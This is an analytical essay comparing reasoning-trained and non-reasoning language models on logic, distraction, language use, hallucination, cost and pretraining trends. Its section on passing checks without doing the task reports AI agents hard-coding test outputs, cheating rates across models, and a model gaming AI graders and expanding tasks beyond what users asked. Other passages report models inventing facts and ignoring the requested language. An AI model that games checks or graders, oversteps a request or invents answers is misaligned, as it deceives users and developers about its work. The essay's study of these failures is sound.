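Reasoning training could also teach a habit that suits mathematics and gets in the way elsewhere. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested this with 200 short arguments, 20 for each of ten patterns of inference. The model had to say whether the conclusion follows, with "undetermined" as a third option. In some patterns formal logic and everyday judgment agree, and in others they part:

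| Premise | Conclusion | Everyday judgment | Formal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| You must tell the truth | You must tell the truth or lie | does not follow | follows |
| 2 + 2 is not 5 | If 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is outside | does not follow | follows |
| You may have cake or fruit | You may have cake | follows | does not follow |
| It might be raining | It might not be raining | follows | does not follow |

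The second row looks absurd, but in classical logic an "if" statement with a false condition is automatically true.

The researchers ran four open reasoning models and three non-reasoning ones, three times each. The reasoning models matched everyday judgment almost perfectly where it agrees with logic, but far less often where the two differ, and almost never on arguments like the one about the blue car. Non-reasoning models prompted for a chain of thought, including some built on the same base as a reasoning model, often did better, though still not well. On three of the ten patterns, no model matched everyday judgment even half the time.

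One could object that the reasoning models were right and had merely applied the stricter of two legitimate interpretations. To a logician, at least, "Does it follow?" is a question about logic. The everyday labels came from the research literature and from annotators trained in logic, not from a survey of ordinary speakers.

Ozeki and colleagues tested that by telling the models which interpretation to use. They scored each model by its rate of agreement with formal logic minus its rate of agreement with everyday judgment, on the patterns where the two conflict. Asking for formal logic worked well. Asking for common sense worked less well, and no model scored below about −0.65. A model that never answers "undetermined" would get that score by agreeing with everyday judgment about 82% of the time. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models stayed near zero, so they agreed with formal logic about as often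 as with everyday judgment even when explicitly asked to use common sense. It seems that the models default to the strict interpretation and that instructions only partly override this.

It is less clear how much of the habit comes from reinforcement learning. Comparing pairs of models built on the same base rules out differences in pretraining, but Olmo's Instruct models also had some reinforcement learning. The test covers only open models of modest size.

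### Distraction and overthinking

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer. Each problem also had a second version containing a red herring, a passage of typically 37 words that looks relevant but does not affect the answer. Both versions were posed with and without a request for an explanation, and the models answered each of the four resulting prompts five times, for about 45,000 scored answers. Another language model graded the answers against the known solutions, and a second grader agreed with 97.6% of a sample of those grades.

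All but one of the models did worse with the red herring. On average it cost 12 percentage points. The last column below divides the points each group lost by its accuracy on the clean problems:

| Models | Number | Clean problems | With red herring | Points lost | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
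| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection against a red herring, a passage that plays no part in the steps to the answer, because the differences in points lost are well within the range of chance. Asking for an explanation did not protect against it either, since this raised accuracy by about 6 points with or without the red herring.

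Relative to their accuracy on the clean problems, however, the reasoning models lost less. A red herring cannot lower a model's score on a problem it never solves, and weaker models have more such problems. When Akimitsu excluded the problems that each model had never solved in their clean version, the average loss rose from 12.6 to 17.1 points. The same correction would probably increase the loss most for the models without a reasoning mode. The claim that reasoning offers no protection is therefore too strong, although five models are too few to establish that it does protect.

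Even with the red herring, the reasoning models got more problems right than the models without a reasoning mode did on clean problems. The examination is evidence that reasoning does not make a model robust to distraction, but not that non-reasoning models are as good.

Reasoning did affect how the models failed. With the red herring, models that reason by default changed their answers slightly more often across the five runs. Models with no reasoning mode changed theirs slightly less often, which suggests that they were repeating the same wrong answer. A user who asks twice therefore has a slightly better chance of noticing when a reasoning model has been misled. The effect is tiny, about one extra change of answer in every 13 sets of five runs.

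The red herring lowered scores most on problems that looked easy, where a person is also least likely to check the answer. Scores fell by 17.6 points on the problems a model had itself rated easiest, compared with 6.1 points on those it had rated hardest.

Models can become more distracted when they reason for longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which accuracy fell as the chain of thought grew. In one task, the model had to count a few objects in a question that included irrelevant figures. The answer to "how many fruits do you have?" was two, but the question also gave a probability about the variety of apple. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more they used the irrelevant details. OpenAI's models were less distracted by these details but tended to treat the question as a famous puzzle it resembled.

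Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With little reasoning, models relied mainly on hours of study. With more reasoning, they gave weight to factors that were plausible but less useful than hours of study, such as sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this, so the errors came more from a lack of evidence against the weaker factors than from an inability to identify the best one.

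Gema and colleagues chose these tasks to find failures, and longer thinking helps on most benchmarks. Newer models still show traces of the problem. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with thinking on when Tang gave them BrainBench's trick questions in Chinese, though by only 3 to 5 points. The 2026 models in Akimitsu's examination were still easy to distract, but the red herring did not make the models use more resources. They seem to have been misled early rather than through long reasoning.

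### Keeping to the requested language

A model can also solve a problem and ignore part of the request. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave eight models mathematics problems in eight languages, at four levels from school exercises to the hardest olympiad problems, and told them to reason and answer in a given language. The last column counts the languages in which a model gave fewer than 90% of its answers in the requested language at the hardest level:

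| Model | Type | Average accuracy | Languages below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | non-reasoning | 15.6% | 1 of 8 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | reasoning | 32.5% | 6 of 8 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | non-reasoning | 50.4% | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | reasoning | 62.3% | 0 of 8 |

Three other reasoning models (two small ones trained on R1's output and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think) each fell short in six or seven languages, while Google's non-reasoning Gemma 3 did not fall short in any.

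The decline was often sudden. Olmo gave 77.6% of its answers in Chinese on the easiest Chinese problems and 13.9% one level up. For the larger of the two models trained on R1's output, the share of answers in Swahili fell from 85.3% to 1.6% over the same step, while accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7% even though the problems were harder. The model had switched to a language in which it was better at mathematics, which a reward based only on the final answer would encourage.

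Qwen3-30B Thinking avoided this failure. When asked to work in Arabic, it never reasoned in Arabic at any level of difficulty, but it still answered in the requested language. It was also the most accurate of the eight models. Developers can also reward language use directly, as Guo and colleagues did to keep R1's chain of thought in the target language, though this slightly lowered performance. The four models that failed all had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the problem may be more typical of small reasoning models than of leading ones.

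### Made-up answers

Facts are a harder case, because thinking for longer cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) gave an early sign of trouble. These are its results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures:

| Model | Correct | Made up |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more true and more false ones. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 gave no definite answer to about 37% of them and o3 to only 8%. Of the questions they answered, o1 got about 75% right and o3 about 64%. The smaller o4-mini had less knowledge than either but still answered most questions.

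That comparison was between reasoning models, so it did not show that reasoning training itself causes models to make things up. By 2026, turning thinking on could help with factual questions. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored about 13 percentage points higher on SimpleQA-Verified at maximum effort than with thinking off, though the gain at high effort was negligible. A long chain of thought may bring up related facts that help the model find or confirm the one it needs. These scores count only correct answers, so they do not show how often V4-Pro admitted ignorance or made something up on the 42% of questions it did not get right at maximum effort.

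The training reward gives a reason to expect models to guess. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". When 4 of 16 attempts in a group are right, DeepSeek's formula gives "I don't know" and a confident wrong answer the same advantage, −0.58, so training makes both less likely.

Training a model to abstain means changing those numbers. Suppose a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining costs nothing. A guess with probability q of being right then has an expected reward of

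q − (1 − q) × c

which is positive only if q is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). With c = 1 the model should answer when it has a better than even chance, and with c = 9 only when it is at least 90% sure. Now suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, 10 are wrong and 2 abstain, with c = 1. The mean reward is −0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.86, so abstaining has an advantage of +0.44, compared with +1.60 for a right answer and −0.73 for a wrong one. Training now makes abstaining more likely.

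This is a good reply to the objection that reasoning training must make models confidently invent answers, but it is limited because the model needs some internal sign of which answers are unreliable. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested had become better at estimating their overall success rate but were often poor at predicting which tasks they would fail. A model can also abstain too often to be useful. In the inference test by Ozeki and colleagues, the non-reasoning model Olmo 3.1 Instruct answered "undetermined" up to 95% of the time.

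### Passing the check without doing the task

A check is always a stand-in for what the developer wants, and reinforcement learning rewards any output that passes it. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming problem. One solves it, two others pass by looking up the test cases and returning the expected outputs, and the other 13 fail. With 3 passes in 16, each pass has an advantage of about +2.1, so the update strengthens the two cheats as much as the real solution.

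The imbalance can grow over many problems because the same cheat may work on all of them, while real solutions differ from one problem to the next. Taken literally, the idealised theory of Cheng and colleagues implies that a cheat that always passed would eventually replace honest methods that passed only some of the time, because it would earn more reward across the training problems. Real training is less extreme, and a model that never tries the cheat cannot learn it, but the theory still gives a reason to fix a rare exploit early.

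Current models differ enormously in how often they do this sort of thing. The security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026):

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate of cheating is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the rates for the two Google models differ by a factor of about eight. All these developers use reinforcement learning heavily, so it does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. The quality of the checks, and whether developers look for cheating and penalise it, probably matter more. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% per run, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs is about 55% if runs are independent.

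Cheating can also inflate capability results. A model that passes a test by exploiting it looks more capable than it is, and also more consistent, because the exploit may work every time. Benchmarks with weak checks will therefore overstate the abilities of models that have learned to exploit checks, and non-reasoning models have had less opportunity to learn this.

Developers can replace a narrow check with a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model uses to grade the answer. A legal memo might earn points for finding the relevant cases, addressing the other side's best argument and reaching a usable recommendation. Rubrics are the most promising way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that lack automatic checks, because a model can grade millions of answers, far too many for experts to read. This answers much of the objection that rewards are scarce.

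When an AI grader is the check on a model's work, the model can learn to produce what the grader scores highly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at this, and notes that such output may not match what the user intended. He reports that the model often expands a task beyond the user's request, and that most feedback on it has been negative, though people agree that it is extremely capable. This is one commentator's reading of users' reactions, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the company trained Astra against AI graders.

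The complaint can be true even though Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. An agent that adds three unrequested sections to a report because graders tend to reward thoroughness has broken no rule, so a test for cheating would not normally count it.

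## How the balance between the two types could shift

The balance between reasoning-trained and non-reasoning models can mean four things: which type scores higher, which type people use more, whether developers still sell both types, and how developers allocate their training compute. These can change independently. For example, reasoning-trained models could score highest on every benchmark while models still answered most requests without reasoning first.

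### Which type scores higher

Epoch AI calculates that the top score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The two rates mostly describe different periods, however. The non-reasoning line begins with GPT-4 in March 2023 and ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, although developers went on releasing models that answer directly. Epoch AI's scores allow a comparison between some of those models and the best reasoning model available at the time:

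| Answers directly | Released | Score | Best reasoning model at the time | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | o1 | 142.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 140.6 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 143.8 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | 143.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 18 |

From February to September 2025, the best score in the direct-answering column rose by 6 points and the best reasoning score rose by 7, so the gap between the two types changed little. Qwen3-Max's score is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8.

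The 18-point gap in 2026 is between GPT-5.5 Instant, which belongs to OpenAI's fast tier, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which belongs to its most expensive one. The ordinary GPT-5.5 leads Instant by 15 points, only slightly more than o1's 13-point lead over GPT-4o in late 2024. Developers have probably stopped trying to build the strongest possible model that answers directly. The nearest substitute is a frontier model with its thinking switched off, which still trails far behind the same model with thinking on.

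### Which type people use more

Some of the best public data on use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic, mostly from the year to November 2025. Over 2025, the share of tokens that went through reasoning models grew from almost nothing to more than half.

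That share counts every token a reasoning model reads or writes, so it overstates the share of requests these models handle. If every prompt has 1,000 tokens, a direct answer has 500 and a reasoned answer has 10,000, then a direct request uses 1,500 tokens and a reasoned one uses 11,000. Reasoning models would then account for half of all tokens with only 12% of requests. With prompts of 20,000 tokens, as when someone pastes in a large amount of code, they would have to handle 41% of requests to reach half of all tokens.

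It is doubtful that OpenRouter's traffic represents wider use, though Aubakirova and colleagues consider it representative. OpenRouter's customers pick their own models and pay by the token, whereas many people use a chatbot's default setting or write code through a subscription. The mix of models also changes fast. Chinese open models averaged 13% of weekly tokens in the year the study covered, and Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts them above 50% by June 2026. DeepSeek's models alone were processing 3 trillion tokens a day, a rate that would reach the study's 100 trillion in about five weeks.

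Much of that DeepSeek traffic went to V4 Flash, which can run with thinking on or off. Token counts by model are therefore an increasingly poor measure of which type of answer people are getting. The share of requests answered with thinking on would be more informative, but it would still count a 200-token chain of thought the same as one of 20,000.

### From two products to one

In late 2024 the two types were separate products, and ChatGPT users switched between o1 for reasoning and GPT-4o for quick replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, combined both in one model and let users turn reasoning on or off. That August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented a single system with a router, software that estimates what each request needs and chooses between a quick answer and longer reasoning.

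Later models offered finer control over reasoning. According to AI Central, GPT-5.2 gave developers five levels of reasoning in December 2025, the lowest being "none". From February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set its own depth of thinking by default, though developers could override it with one of four effort levels. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, had low, medium and high levels. By September, OpenAI had dropped the option to turn reasoning off from GPT-6 Astra.

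Some developers still release reasoning and non-reasoning models separately. Alibaba released a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with both modes in April 2025, then released separate Instruct (non-reasoning) and Thinking (reasoning) versions in July. On Epoch AI's index, the combined model scored 139.6, the Instruct version 139.0 and the Thinking version 144.8. Alibaba may have found that two separate models did these jobs better than one, although three more months of work could also explain the higher reasoning score. OpenAI was also still releasing a separate Instant model in May 2026.

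Developers have a good reason to want the merger. Interconnects' *A taxonomy for next-generation reasoning models* argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning had left models overthinking easy problems, and that switches and thinking budgets left users to judge difficulty. The aim was a model that matches its effort to the problem. Automatic effort relieves users of that job, but a hard question may now get a quick answer without the user knowing that the model did little reasoning. On a flat-rate subscription, the developer also saves money when the router chooses the short answer, while the user bears the consequences of any mistake.

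### When a longer answer pays

A simple calculation shows how much thinking a request is worth. Suppose a direct answer takes 500 tokens, a reasoned one takes 10,000, and both cost $10 per million tokens. The direct answer then costs half a cent and the reasoned one 10 cents, a difference of 9.5 cents. Reasoning pays when a mistake costs more than

break-even cost = extra cost of reasoning ÷ reduction in the error rate

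| Error rate, direct → reasoned | Reasoning pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|
| 50% → 10% | $0.24 |
| 20% → 10% | $0.95 |
| 2% → 1% | $9.50 |

Most professional work easily meets the first two thresholds. The third is harder to meet for casual questions, because reasoning can add little when a model already answers 98% of them correctly.

Reasoning has an advantage on long tasks. For example, if an agent must get 20 steps right in a row, and thinking at every step raises its success rate per step from 98% to 99.5%, its chance of failing the task falls from 33% to 10%. The extra tokens cost $1.90 for the whole task, which is worth paying if a failed task costs more than about $8, or eight minutes of work by someone paid $60 an hour.

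Falling token prices also favour reasoning, since a tenfold cut in price lowers every threshold tenfold. Lower prices do not shorten the wait, however. At 100 tokens a second, the direct answer takes 5 seconds and the reasoned one takes 100. The longer wait matters little to someone who leaves an agent running overnight, but it rules out long reasoning for a voice assistant or for software that completes code as the programmer types.

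A cheap way of checking answers can reverse the result. Suppose a program can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the user keeps asking until an answer passes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the average number of attempts is 1 ÷ q, so

cost per correct answer = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) ÷ q

If short attempts succeed 80% of the time, long attempts succeed 90% of the time, and checking is free, a correct answer costs 0.6 cents with short attempts and 11 cents with long ones. Short attempts stay cheaper until each check costs about 76 cents, the price of 45 seconds of the same person's time.

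Short attempts without reasoning lose most of their cost advantage on hard problems. If a short attempt succeeds 5% of the time and a long one with reasoning succeeds 60% of the time, a correct answer costs an average of 10 cents with short attempts and 17 cents with long ones, assuming checking is free. Reasoning becomes cheaper once each check costs more than about a third of a cent.

The check also has to be very accurate. If it wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, then 49% of the answers it accepts on the hard problem will be wrong when the attempts are short, compared with 3% when they are long, because short attempts produce so many more bad answers.

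All this assumes that each new attempt has an independent chance of success. If the direct model fails the same problems every time, retrying is useless, and it is better to try a short answer first and send only the failures to the reasoning model. If the first stage succeeds 80% of the time and checking is free, this costs an average of 2.5 cents per request. If the reasoning model then solves half of the remaining problems, the overall success rate is 90%, the same as when it answers every request, at a quarter of the price. A router is meant to achieve a similar saving without a checker, by predicting the difficulty of each request in advance.

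Reasoning models can also use repeated attempts. Interconnects notes that Anthropic got some of its Claude 4 results by sampling several answers in parallel and using an internal scoring model to select the best. Interconnects also describes o1-pro, which plausibly worked in a similar way, as the most consistent model its author had tried. A checker therefore gives direct answering an advantage only where short attempts succeed often enough to be worth repeating.

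### Learning from reasoning models

Non-reasoning models can improve by training on the output of reasoning models. Once a program has confirmed a reasoning model's answer, developers can use the steps that led to it as a training example. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that such examples can improve non-reasoning models as well as the next reasoning model. The clearest case is DeepSeek's V3, whose tuning data came partly from an internal version of R1.

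DeepSeek's update to V3 suggests how much this can narrow the gap. The original V3 scored 133.1 on Epoch AI's index, and R1, released a month later, scored 139.7. The updated V3, released in March 2025, two months after R1, scored 137.1, which closed 60% of the gap. This evidence is only suggestive, because the confidence intervals for the two versions of V3 overlap and DeepSeek may have changed more than the training examples. In May, an updated R1 scored 142.0, which widened the gap again to about 5 points.

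This pattern can continue indefinitely. If the leader gains r points a year and the follower reaches each level L years later, the gap stays at r × L. With reasoning models gaining 14 points a year, non-reasoning models six months behind would always trail by 7 points, close to the gaps in the 2025 comparisons. The gap would narrow only if gains were copied to non-reasoning models faster or reasoning models improved more slowly.

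Training a direct-answering model to imitate a reasoning model also tends to make its answers longer, as it did for DeepSeek's V2.5. As the model writes out more of its working, it loses the speed and cost advantage that was the reason to use it, and at some point it is effectively a reasoning model. Learning to get the same result in fewer tokens would be more useful, but it is harder.

### The return of pretraining

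Reinforcement learning took a growing share of training compute in 2024 and 2025. According to a comment in *tdko's Shortform*, xAI said it used similar amounts of compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning on Grok 4, released in July 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's base models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning.

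That changed in 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well each of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 predicts a fixed body of text that was kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(average of ln P), where P is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next

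GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models below 0.8. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. Pachocki reports that OpenAI had been setting its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and that a model at about 0.76 (47%) was the first to produce groundbreaking results on them.

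*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two joined straight lines to these data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would take 22 months at the first rate and about three months at the second.

Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating its own development. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, goes further and argues that the default explanation should be a backlog, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute. The acceleration would then be partly a one-off catch-up and a poor guide to progress in 2027.

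The measurement also has weaknesses. The test text is OpenAI's own code, a narrow sample of what models must predict. Mowshowitz notes that there is little of it, and that a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have affected the comparison with the oldest models. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The low values are more believable because Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same text with the same tokens, roughly level with the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. However, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites researchers at Google DeepMind who say that a low score does not prove accuracy.

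Anthropic's speed-up may have a different cause from the one METR proposes, which is AI help with research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each show a single doubling of pace on Epoch AI's index, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic's doubling could therefore have the same cause as OpenAI's, the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, but a year later. The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because METR thought causes other than AI help had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, when Anthropic's pace doubled.

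### Why better pretraining may lift both types

A better base model gives better direct answers, as happened with GPT-4.5. It also makes reinforcement learning more productive, at least in the chess and mathematics experiments of Shen and colleagues. Pachocki attributes the first reasoning models to this effect, saying that GPT-4 had become good enough at using a chain of thought that it was worth training that skill further.

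Whether reasoning or non-reasoning models gain more from better pretraining depends on the task. Suppose better pretraining raises a model's accuracy per step from 98% to 99%, and the model cannot correct its mistakes. Its accuracy then rises from 90% to 95% when it answers a 5-step problem directly, and from 36% to 61% when it answers a problem that takes a 50-step chain of thought. Non-reasoning mode gains more on a benchmark where a model already scores near the maximum with thinking on, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro does on the HMMT mathematics contest, because almost any further progress will narrow the gap between the two modes.

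Stronger pretraining could also reduce the need for written reasoning. IT之家 reports that Kaplan, replying to Pachocki, accepted that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it in the chain of thought. This is the most promising development for direct answering, because a problem that once took thousands of reasoning tokens might then take none. A reasoning-trained model built on the same base would also benefit, because it could spend its tokens on problems that are still too hard to solve without written reasoning.

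Regulation could instead favor reasoning models. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on log-perplexity, that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that such a limit would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning. It would hold back non-reasoning models, which depend most on pretraining, while reasoning models could still improve.

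### Three scenarios

If reinforcement learning keeps making models more consistent, and people give them longer tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, the advantage of reasoning-trained models will grow. Evidence for this would be a widening gap between scores with thinking on and off across successive versions of the same model, on tests where neither score is close to the maximum. A comparison between a company's slowest and fastest models, such as the one that showed an 18-point gap in May 2026, would not be enough.

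Direct answering would become more competitive with reasoning if pretraining continued to improve at close to its 2026 pace and models learned to do more of their reasoning internally. A model with thinking off would then match the reasoning models of a few months earlier, and that delay, which was roughly half a year in the 2025 comparisons, would shrink with each release. The answers would have to stay short, since a model that catches up by writing ten times as much has in effect become a reasoning model.

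The two types could also merge if models became so good at judging difficulty that neither users nor developers had a reason to keep an off switch for reasoning or a separate fast model. GPT-6 Astra already has no off switch, but OpenAI's Instant line shows that there was still demand for a fast model as of May 2026. The clearest sign of a merger would be usage records showing that a single model uses almost no thinking tokens on easy requests and tens of thousands on hard ones, with no loss of accuracy compared with running everything at maximum effort.
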